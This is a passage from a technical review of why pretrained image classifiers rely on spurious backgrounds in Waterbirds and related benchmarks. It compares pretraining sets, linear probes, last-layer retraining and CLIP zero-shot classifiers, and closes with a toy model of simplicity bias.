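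They also credit self-attention. In ViT-B/16, the patches that received the most attention lay on the bird's beak, claws and feathers, even for a waterbird on land. When they blocked attention between distant patches, worst-group accuracy fell steadily, and under the tightest restriction the network failed completely on the smallest group. But they applied the restriction only at test time, to a network trained without it, so accuracy was likely to fall somewhat whatever role attention played. The DeiT networks are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they have the same self-attention and still scored below 50%. Self-attention therefore can't be sufficient without the right pretraining.

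### Linear probes on frozen networks

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, trained linear probes on Waterbirds with ERM instead of fine-tuning whole networks. They compared 18 networks, some pretrained on ImageNet, some on SWAG (a much larger collection of images labeled by their hashtags), and some on SWAG and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the networks with SWAG versions. RegNetY is a convolutional design, and the number before "GF" indicates how much computation it needs per image.

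| Network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY 128GF | not tested | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 82.1% | 90.1% |

Pretraining on SWAG instead of ImageNet raised scores by 9.5 to 16.2 points for the four networks tested with both. Network size made little difference after ImageNet pretraining alone. ResNet-152 scored 67.1% and ResNet-50 scored 69.7%. After SWAG pretraining, larger networks did clearly better. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that size helped after pretraining on ImageNet-21k but not on ImageNet-1k.

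The best result, 90.1%, came from the features of ViT-H/14, the largest transformer, after training with SWAG and ImageNet. Mehta and colleagues compare it with 89.2% for group DRO. They trained their probe without group labels, but used group labels in the validation set to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights that gave the best worst-group accuracy.

The probe's 0.9-point lead over group DRO means little, because it is no larger than the standard deviation of the probe's score across runs and smaller than the variation in published group DRO scores. The original Waterbirds paper reported 84.6% for group DRO, while *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) appears to put it at 91.6%. The networks also differed. Group DRO used a ResNet-50, and a linear probe on a ResNet-50 reached only 69.7%. So a very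 large network with very large pretraining roughly matched a small network trained with group labels, but this does not show that pretraining is better than group DRO on the same network.

Another misleading comparison in the paper is between an ERM baseline, with 97.3% overall and 72.6% worst-group accuracy, and the probe, with 95.2% and 90.1%. Even if the baseline's worst group were the smallest one, a 27.4% error rate there would mean misclassifying about 3% of all test images, so overall accuracy could not exceed 97.0%. The 97.3% must therefore weight the groups by their share of the training set, whereas Mehta and colleagues compute their own overall accuracy across all test images. This means the two robustness gaps, 24.7 and 5.1 points, are not comparable.

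A probe's score also depends on how the features are scaled. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a standard linear probe favours directions in which the features vary a lot. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The penalty on large weights is then proportional to

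$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background varies along a direction with variance 25 and the bird along one with variance 1, the background can have the same influence on the prediction with a squared weight only one twenty-fifth as large. Whitening removes this advantage by making the features uncorrelated and giving every direction the same variance. Holstege and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the task. It did not clearly help on the language task MultiNLI, where the spurious feature may not have high variance.

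Whitening raises the score about as much as SWAG does, so a low score in Mehta and colleagues' table doesn't show that a network's features lack information about the bird. The information may lie in a direction that the probe penalises. Larger pretraining sets could help by adding information about birds or by making existing information more prominent, and these probes can't show which.

### Spurious features learned from ImageNet

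In Waterbirds, the misleading correlation is in the data for the new task, but ImageNet also has misleading correlations, which a network may learn during pretraining. For example, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that about 15% of the training images of hummingbirds clearly show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. Several ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", even when a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, was sitting on the feeder.

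To find such cues, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the main directions in which a network's features vary within each class. One person inspected ten of these directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the ones marked spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph contains the spurious feature for its class but not the object itself.

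Their score, the spurious AUC (area under the curve), compares these photographs with ordinary images of the class. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$. Then, apart from ties,

$$\text{AUC}_k=P\big(p_k(x_{\text{object}})>p_k(x_{\text{cue}})\big),$$

where $x_{\text{object}}$ is a random ImageNet validation image of class $k$ and $x_{\text{cue}}$ is a random photograph showing only the cue. For hummingbirds, it is the probability that a picture of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a picture of a feeder. A value of 1 means that the classifier always ranks the object higher, and 0.5 means that it can't tell the two sets apart. Neuhaus and colleagues average the score over the 100 classes.

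| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 | 17% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.939 | 0.892 | 34% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 24% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.919 | 0.892 | 37% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 | 46% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved all five networks, but fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k then removed between a sixth and almost half of that gain. Neuhaus and colleagues write that fine-tuning ViT-B "does not hurt much", which is fair for that network but less so for the others. Two versions of Swin, another transformer, instead improved with fine-tuning, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898.

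The likely reason for the gain is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags. Training a network to label feeders encourages it to distinguish them from hummingbirds. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removes the feeder class, so feeders become useful evidence for "hummingbird" again. If so, the labels matter more than the number of images, and some results with other datasets support this. A ResNet-50 trained with the help of a billion Instagram images scored 0.850, practically the same as the 0.851 for one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. But a related network, ResNeXt-50, rose from 0.783 to 0.857 with the Instagram images, so more images may help in some cases.

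ImageNet fine-tuning after SWAG pretraining has the opposite effect in the Waterbirds probes, raising worst-group accuracy by 2 to 8 points. ImageNet-1k contains many precisely labeled bird species, which should help a network tell waterbirds from landbirds. But a network trained on the same images also learns to associate hummingbirds with feeders, so a single round of training can reduce reliance on one spurious feature and increase it for another.

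The way Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs probably exaggerates the benefit of ImageNet-21k. They accepted a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers, one of them a ConvNeXt-B, mistook the cue for the class. This favours photographs that ImageNet-1k networks get wrong, so a network trained differently could do better simply because it gets other photographs wrong. This selection might also explain why the ConvNeXt networks start so low. Because all the cues come from ImageNet-1k, the test would also miss any new cues a network learned from a larger dataset.

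A high AUC can also hide frequent errors. One ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, has an AUC of 0.93 for the class "quill", yet it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". The AUC is high because photographs of real quills usually get a still higher "quill" probability. For "puck", Neuhaus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69 and a misclassification rate of 100%. The puck in the training images is often tiny or invisible, and they conclude that the network learned to recognise ice hockey players instead.

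### Is Waterbirds still a good test for recent networks?

The large gains on Waterbirds might not carry over to other tasks, because ImageNet pretraining suits this dataset unusually well. Indigo buntings, for example, are both an ImageNet-1k class and one of the species in the Caltech collection from which Waterbirds takes its birds. A network that can already tell such species apart has little left to learn during fine-tuning. Nothing in ImageNet prepares a network as directly for classifying hair colour, which may be another reason the gains on CelebA are small.

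Waterbirds is also artificial. Pasting a bird onto a new scene can leave a sharp outline and mismatched light, which might make the bird easier to separate from the background than in a real photograph.

Some recent networks may hardly use the Waterbirds background at all. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, wanted to test whether they could remove a spurious feature from three pretrained networks: a ViT, DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and SigLIP (trained on images and captions, much like CLIP). Their score was

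$$\frac{a_{\text{removed}}-a_{\text{biased}}}{a_{\text{balanced}}-a_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy of a probe. The biased probe learns from the Waterbirds training set, the balanced probe learns from data without the correlation, and the third is the biased probe retrained after removal of the features most associated with the background. The score shows how much of the damage the removal repairs. They dropped it because the networks "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". If the biased probe is almost as accurate as the balanced one, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise.

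This remark is made in passing in an appendix, with no accuracies or explanation. It can't hold for every network of this kind, since Mehta and colleagues' probe on an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 reached only 65.3% on the worst group. It also concerns only probes, not the multimodal language models in which *SpurLens* found background errors.

Results for newer networks are indirect. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes the successor to DINOv2, reports that a linear probe on its features reached 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photographs labelled by species. Telling waterbirds from landbirds should be easier, but iNaturalist photographs usually show organisms in their natural surroundings, so the score may partly reflect reliance on the background. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), SigLIP 2 behaved much like CLIP when classifying vehicles in NICO++.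 The same paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds for a CLIP network combined with AFR, a method that trains a probe with extra weight on images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. That is slightly below what Ghosal and colleagues obtained from ViT-B/16 with ordinary fine-tuning, so a newer network does not guarantee a better score.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for deciding whether a benchmark is still informative. Networks trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different training methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar K (the difficulty due to the spurious correlation) do. Waterbirds met all three with a ResNet-50. ImageNetBG, a benchmark that changes the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, failed the first because accuracy barely differed between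 its groups.

Waterbirds could fail in the same way with a better-pretrained network. If K were close to zero for such a network, a high worst-group accuracy would show only that the bird was easy to recognise. Bell and colleagues did not calculate K for networks such as DINOv2 or SigLIP. Anyone using Waterbirds with a new network should calculate K for that network first.

Bell and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is another reason not to generalise from Waterbirds. Across 22 training methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. These rankings compare training methods rather than pretrained networks, but gains from pretraining may not transfer any more reliably. The choice of network can also outweigh the choice of method. On Waterbirds, ViT-B/16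 with plain ERM exceeded the highest worst-group accuracy that Bell and colleagues list, which is 87.0% with a ResNet-50.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* includes a harder version of Waterbirds that could restore some of the test's value. In this version, the background matches the bird in 100% of training images. A classifier trained on it in the ordinary way has no exceptions to learn from, so it relies on whichever the pretrained features make easier to use, the bird or the background.

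## Do the features lack the object, or does the classifier ignore it?

A network can misclassify waterbirds on land because its features describe birds poorly, or because its final layer gives the background too much weight. In most image classifiers, the earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. The final layer is a linear classifier that, for two classes, predicts the sign of $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The features contain the core feature if some choice of $w$ classifies every group well. The classifier uses the core feature if its own weights do. With $\hat w$ for the weights that training produced and $w^*$ for the weights with the highest worst-group accuracy on the same features,

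$$\text{WGA}(\hat w)=\text{WGA}(w^*)-\big[\text{WGA}(w^*)-\text{WGA}(\hat w)\big].$$

The first term on the right measures what the features contain. The bracket measures how much accuracy the classifier loses by weighting the features badly. Larger networks or more pretraining data could improve either term. Researchers estimate the first term by training a new linear classifier on data in which bird and background are unrelated.

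### Testing for the bird without the background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
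|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that saw no exceptions in training recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on grey images. It had learned the birds, but the background overrode them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the two parts:

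$$s(\text{bird on scene})\approx s(\text{bird})+s(\text{scene}).$$

If a gull contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network outputs "landbird", even though it detected the gull.

The network in the bottom row of the table complicates this account. It was trained only on grey images, so it can't have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it reached just 75.2% on images with backgrounds. Unfamiliar scenery may lower accuracy by itself, or the network may already have learned to link birds to scenes during ImageNet pretraining. The same causes could explain some of the standard network's 20-point drop.

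Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the scene and the bird became the spurious feature. With the usual 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole images and 93.1% on scenes without birds. The bird and the scene interfered with each other's recognition about equally, so the background isn't clearly the easier cue for a pretrained ResNet-50.

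### Last-layer retraining

If the features already describe the bird, changing the final layer should be enough to raise worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting. They first train the whole network with ERM on the biased data, without group labels. They then discard the final layer, freeze everything before it, and compute the features of held-out images whose groups they know. They draw equal numbers of these images from each group. The Waterbirds validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced set contains 4 × 133 = 532 images. CelebA's has 182 blond men, so a balanced set contains 728.

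On this balanced set of $m$ images, with labels $y_i=\pm1$, they fit a new linear classifier by logistic regression:

$$\min_w\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

The second term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. This helps because there are only 532 images to fit 2,048 weights. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

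| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| ERM, then last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

A linear classifier trained on a few hundred images can't learn to detect birds from scratch, so the features must already have contained the necessary information. Average accuracy fell because it weights the majority groups most heavily.

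The comparison with group DRO is not quite even. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the validation set, but it also trains on those images, which include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer on the original training images works less well. A plausible reason is that the network has memorised the exceptions in those images, so its features may separate them more cleanly than new ones.

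A successful refit doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature from the task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, which determined the label. They trained a small network from scratch on images in which the digit always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a new linear classifier on its features separated coats from dresses well. As a control, they refitted the last layer of a network trained only on the digits, using the two-part images. It reached 92.1% on coats and dresses, about the same as the network that had seen clothes during training, so features learned for digits were evidently good enough for clothes. For cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, the control reached only 61.4%.

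Refitting the last layer also can't correct every bias. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture must therefore lie in the features.

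### Does retraining remove the spurious feature?

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the method on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions, which the network had to classify as benign or malignant. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in almost half of the benign training photographs and in none of the malignant ones. To test malignant lesions with patches, Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto existing photographs.

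They report that worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 85.8% on skin lesions. These figures follow the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, a different group was worst in each dataset, with an accuracy of 91.3% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on skin lesions. Worst-group accuracy usually means the accuracy of whichever group is worst at the time, and by that definition the gain on skin lesions is 13.3 points instead of 21.4.

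Le and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, each of which computes one of the features. Some responded mainly to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining removed the patch neurons by setting their weights to zero, but it kept some of the third kind. The evidence consists of selected examples and heat maps, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

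The group accuracies give a further reason for doubt, because the patch made more difference after retraining than before. The network initially recognised 65.0% of malignant lesions with a patch and 64.4% without one. After retraining, it recognised 98.6% with a patch and 85.8% without. The pasting may explain this. Balancing the groups removes only the correlation that the group labels describe, and traces of the pasting could have served as a new spurious feature, since the balanced data had pasted patches on malignant lesions and real ones on benign lesions.

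### Pretrained networks matter more than robust training

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to measure feature quality. They trained networks with different methods and recorded worst-group accuracy, then refitted each network's last layer on balanced data and measured worst-group accuracy again. If group DRO produced better features than ERM, it should still have higher worst-group accuracy after the refit. The results below are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

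| Training method | Waterbirds, before refit | Waterbirds, after refit | CelebA, before refit | CelebA, after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, full training | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |

After the refit, group DRO's lead of more than 20 points on Waterbirds disappeared, and its lead of more than 46 points on CelebA shrank to less than two, so its main effect was on the final layer. The same seems true of early stopping, which made a large difference to group DRO before the refit and a small one afterwards. On CelebA, training without a penalty on large weights gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. The strong penalty that group DRO needed in the original Waterbirds experiments may therefore have worked mostly by changing how the last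 layer weighted the features.

The choice of pretrained network had a larger effect on the features. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA with ERM. The models included older convolutional networks, ConvNeXt networks and several kinds of vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, with or without labels. They also trained 40 models on satellite images and 40 on chest x-rays. For every model, they plotted average accuracy on the task against worst-group accuracy before and after the refit.

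Before the refit, worst-group accuracy was only loosely related to average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy near 20% although their average accuracies differed. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, although its average accuracy was lower than ConvNeXt-XLarge's (95.45% versus 96.2%). After the refit, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy on every dataset except the chest x-rays. For both convolutional networks and transformers, a linear classifier could better read the core feature from the features of networks that were better at the task overall.

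Izmailov and colleagues used the same default training settings for all the networks and acknowledge that these were poorly suited to some transformers. A poorly trained network would score low on both axes, which would by itself strengthen the straight-line trend. The models also differ in design, parameter count and pretraining at once, so the plots can't isolate the effect of each.

On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% before the refit and 97.2% after it. Ghosal and colleagues got 89.3% with a transformer, ViT-B/16, which is almost the same as ConvNeXt's score before the refit. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so self-attention isn't necessary for a score this high.

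Much of this quality comes from pretraining and little from training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a linear classifier on balanced data, and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Mehta and colleagues reached only 69.7% with an ordinary linear probe on a ResNet-50, trained on the biased data. For a ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-21k alone, worst-group accuracy after the refit was 94.0% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features. Fine-tuning added more on CelebA, where the best score was 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

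Pretraining is less well suited to FMOW, a dataset of satellite images showing 62 types of building and land use, grouped by region of the world. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 41.6% after the refit, and the best network in the study reached 50.6%. The researchers found no linear classifier that did much better with these features. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to regions, because the refit used images from the same years as the test images, while the original training images were older.

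### Several classifiers on the same CLIP features

CLIP allows an especially direct comparison, since zero-shot classification also amounts to a linear classifier. With $\phi(x)$ for the image's position in the shared embedding space and $\omega$ for the position of a text description, CLIP answers "waterbird" when

$$\phi(x)\cdot\big(\omega_{\text{waterbird}}-\omega_{\text{landbird}}\big)>0.$$

The classifier's weights come from two sentences instead of labelled photographs. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared this classifier with linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of the same large CLIP vision transformer (ViT-L).

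| Classifier on CLIP features, Waterbirds | Worst group | Average | Robustness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.4% | 92.0% | 32.6 |
| Trained with ERM | 70.7% | 98.8% | 28.0 |
| Trained with group DRO, groups guessed by CLIP | 91.1% | 94.3% | 3.3 |
| Trained with group DRO, true groups | 93.2% | 94.4% | 1.2 |

Every row uses the same features, so the 33.8-point difference between the lowest and highest worst-group accuracy comes entirely from the classifier's weights. CLIP's image features contain information about the bird, but the direction given by the words "waterbird" and "landbird" mixes it with information about the scene. The wording of the class names may be part of the reason.

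The features also contain the background. When Setlur and colleagues used CLIP to choose between "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest", its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, far higher than when it classified the birds. Telling CLIP to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy on the birds by only two points, to 61.4%, and describing bird and background together lowered it to 57.4%. Having CLIP label the background of each training image and then using those labels for group DRO, as in the third row, worked better, but it still requires someone to know that the background is the problem.

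On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for zero-shot classification, 54.8% for ERM and 90.8% for group DRO. Training on the biased task data with ERM was therefore worse than using no task data. Setlur and colleagues describe the task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature, but the numbers look more like those for the usual task of predicting hair colour. CLIP identified the supposed spurious feature with 99.2% average accuracy, which is more plausible for gender than for hair colour.

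Setlur and colleagues compared the CLIP networks ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 to study the effect of model size. As the models improved, the zero-shot robustness gap on Waterbirds stayed the same or widened, while the gap for naming the background narrowed. Linear classifiers trained with group DRO improved on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The features therefore improved, but zero-shot robustness did not improve to match. Setlur and colleagues also derive this failure mathematically in a simplified model of training on captions.

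Three networks are weak evidence for a trend. The letter in each name gives the network's size and the number gives the width of each image patch in pixels, so ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have roughly the same number of parameters. Only ViT-L is much larger, and it also uses slightly smaller patches. Setlur and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data doesn't help either, but their image plots separate results only by the three network designs. They have broader evidence on size for text, where one comparison covers eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

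### Separating bird and background in frozen features

Group DRO corrects the classifier's weights. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) instead tried removing the background from the features before training an ordinary classifier on the biased data. They used Waterbirds and three frozen networks: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a RegNetY pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet, and DINOv2.

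They began with individual neurons. For each neuron $i$ and image $x$, they estimated how strongly every pixel affected the neuron's output. Let $A_i^{\text{bird}}(x)$ be the average strength over the bird's pixels and $A_i^{\text{scene}}(x)$ the average over all others. The score of a neuron is the mean difference across the $n$ training images:

$$s_i=\frac1n\sum_{x}\Big(A_i^{\text{bird}}(x)-A_i^{\text{scene}}(x)\Big).$$

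Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring neurons raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. For RegNetY, keeping 350 raised it from 83.5% to 88.0%. But for DINOv2, keeping 100 lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700, almost all of them, made no difference. Most of DINOv2's neurons seem to respond to both bird and background, so deleting neurons removes information about both.

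Information that is mixed across neurons may still be separable along other directions. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained a linear map that splits the features $z$ into a part $z_y$ for the bird, a part $z_c$ for the background and a remainder. It minimises

$$L=\text{CE}(\hat y,y)+\text{CE}(\hat c,c)+10\,\|\hat z-z\|+50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y,z_c).$$

The first two terms are the errors in predicting the bird's class $y$ from $z_y$ and the background $c$ from $z_c$. The third is the error in reconstructing the original features from all three parts, and the last measures the statistical dependence between $z_y$ and $z_c$. Darbinyan and colleagues sampled every group equally often when training the map, to break the correlation. They then kept the 20 main directions of $z_y$ and trained a linear classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.7% for ResNet-50, 90.4% for RegNetY and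 94.0% for DINOv2.

Because the map is linear, the final classifier is still a linear function of the original features. A linear classifier on the original DINOv2 features could therefore have used the weights that gave 94.0%, but ordinary training on the biased data did not produce them. The method needs group labels for the training images, and scoring the neurons also needs outlines of the birds, so it is more useful for understanding features than as an easy fix.

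### What "relies less" can mean

These experiments let us estimate both terms of the equation at the start of this section. In the table, the frozen ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2 results come from Darbinyan and colleagues, the CLIP results from Setlur and colleagues, and the fine-tuned results from Izmailov and colleagues. "Balanced" means the final classifier was trained on data without the correlation or, for CLIP, on biased data using group DRO.

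| Network | Worst group, biased classifier | Worst group, balanced classifier | Loss from weighting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, frozen | 60.2% | 82.9% | 22.7 |
| RegNetY, frozen | 83.5% | 94.1% | 10.6 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 88.5% | 94.6% | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L, frozen | 70.7% | 93.2% | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 68.9% | 91.1% | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 97.2% | 8.3 |

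Replacing the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-Large raised ordinary worst-group accuracy by 20.0 points. About 6 of these points came from features that describe the bird better, and about 14 came from losing less accuracy to the way the classifier weights the features. In this case, the larger model relied less on the background mostly because its classifier gave the bird more influence, despite being trained on the same biased data. The split is approximate because a network close to 100% accuracy has little room left to improve.

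CLIP's balanced score is close to DINOv2's, but its biased score is 17.8 points lower. The two networks would therefore seem nearly equal in a study that refitted the classifier on balanced data, but a user with only biased data would see a large difference. Part of that difference could arise because the two research groups fitted their classifiers differently. Balanced classifiers on a frozen ResNet-50 reached 82.9% in one study and 88.2% in another, so the estimate of what features contain also depends on the method.

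The DINOv2 result also helps explain why Dhimoila and colleagues remarked that recent networks hardly pick up the Waterbirds correlation. Darbinyan and colleagues' biased classifier was 6.1 points less accurate than the balanced one in the worst group, but only 2.4 points less accurate overall, at 95.9%. Overall accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the classifier hardly relied on the background.

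None of these gains requires the features to lose information about the background. Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent change in how well a linear classifier could predict the background from the features after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. On CelebA, however, gender became harder to predict from the features of many networks. The larger CLIP models identified the background more reliably than the smaller ones, and their zero-shot robustness gap for the birds didn't shrink. How much a zero-shot classifier relies on the background depends on the weights it gets from the text descriptions, and better image features alone do not guarantee better weights.

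## How can pretraining make the object easier to learn than the background?

Better-pretrained networks give the bird more influence on the prediction, even when they are trained on the same biased Waterbirds images. Simplicity bias may explain this, because how easily a network learns a feature depends on the representation it starts training with. A lake is probably easier to detect in raw pixels than the shape of a bill, but the bird may be easier to detect in the features of a network that already distinguishes hundreds of bird species.

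### A worked example with two features

This example is an invented illustration. Each image has a label $y$, which is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. A linear classifier receives two numbers per image:

$$x=(a\,y,\; b\,s),\qquad s=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } 0.95,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05.\end{cases}$$

The core feature, the bird, always matches the label and has size $a$. The spurious feature, the background, matches the label 95% of the time and has size $b$. The sizes represent availability, which is how strongly each feature appears in the network's representation.

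Training starts from weights of zero and minimises the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. At zero, every image has the same influence on the weights. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E[y\,x]=\frac{\eta}{2}\,(a,\;0.9\,b).$$

The factor 0.9 is 0.95 − 0.05, because the exceptions cancel part of the majority's influence. For a minority image, the background has the opposite sign to the label, and its margin (the score multiplied by the label, positive when the prediction is right) is

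$$y\,(w\cdot x)=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big(a^2-0.9\,b^2\big).$$

The sizes are squared because a larger input gets a larger weight, which then multiplies that input. The table shows margins in units of $\eta/2$ for $b=1$.

| Core size $a$ | Majority margin | Minority margin | Minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | −0.65 | all wrong |
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 0 | switching point |
| 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.35 | all right |

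The correlation in the data is the same in every row. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 100% when $a/b$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$, without group labels or any loss of information about the background.

### Why longer training does not always solve the problem

If training continued indefinitely, the classifier would end up using only the core feature, whatever the sizes of the two features. The core feature alone can classify every image correctly, and any weight on the background would reduce the margin of the exceptions. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight, and gradient descent approaches that classifier in this setting.

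Getting there can take a long time. With $a=0.5$, $b=1$ and a learning rate of 1, the minority margin falls for more than 15 steps and becomes positive only after roughly 85. Once the majority images have large margins, they contribute little to the gradient, so most of it comes from the minority images, which are 5% of the data. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) reports a similar delay in a toy task where a spurious feature gives the right label with probability $1-\nu$. The networks tended to stay at an accuracy of $1-\nu$ for many iterations, even though a linear classifier could have reached 100%.

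Practitioners often stop training when average validation accuracy stops improving, to avoid overfitting. In the example, average accuracy is already 95% after one step, so they might well stop before the classifier switches to the core feature. A large real network can also fit the exceptions by memorising them, without learning the core feature.

Noise is a more basic obstacle. Birds in photographs may be small, half hidden or turned away, so no representation registers them perfectly. Suppose that the core input is normally distributed around $a\,y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that both classes are equally common. The classifier with the best average accuracy then adds up the evidence from both features, measured in log-odds:

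$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\frac{2a}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}}+s\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}.$$

The background always contributes ±2.94. A typical bird contributes $2(a/\sigma)^2$, which is 2 when $a/\sigma=1$. At that value, even this ideal classifier follows the background when a typical bird appears in the wrong place.

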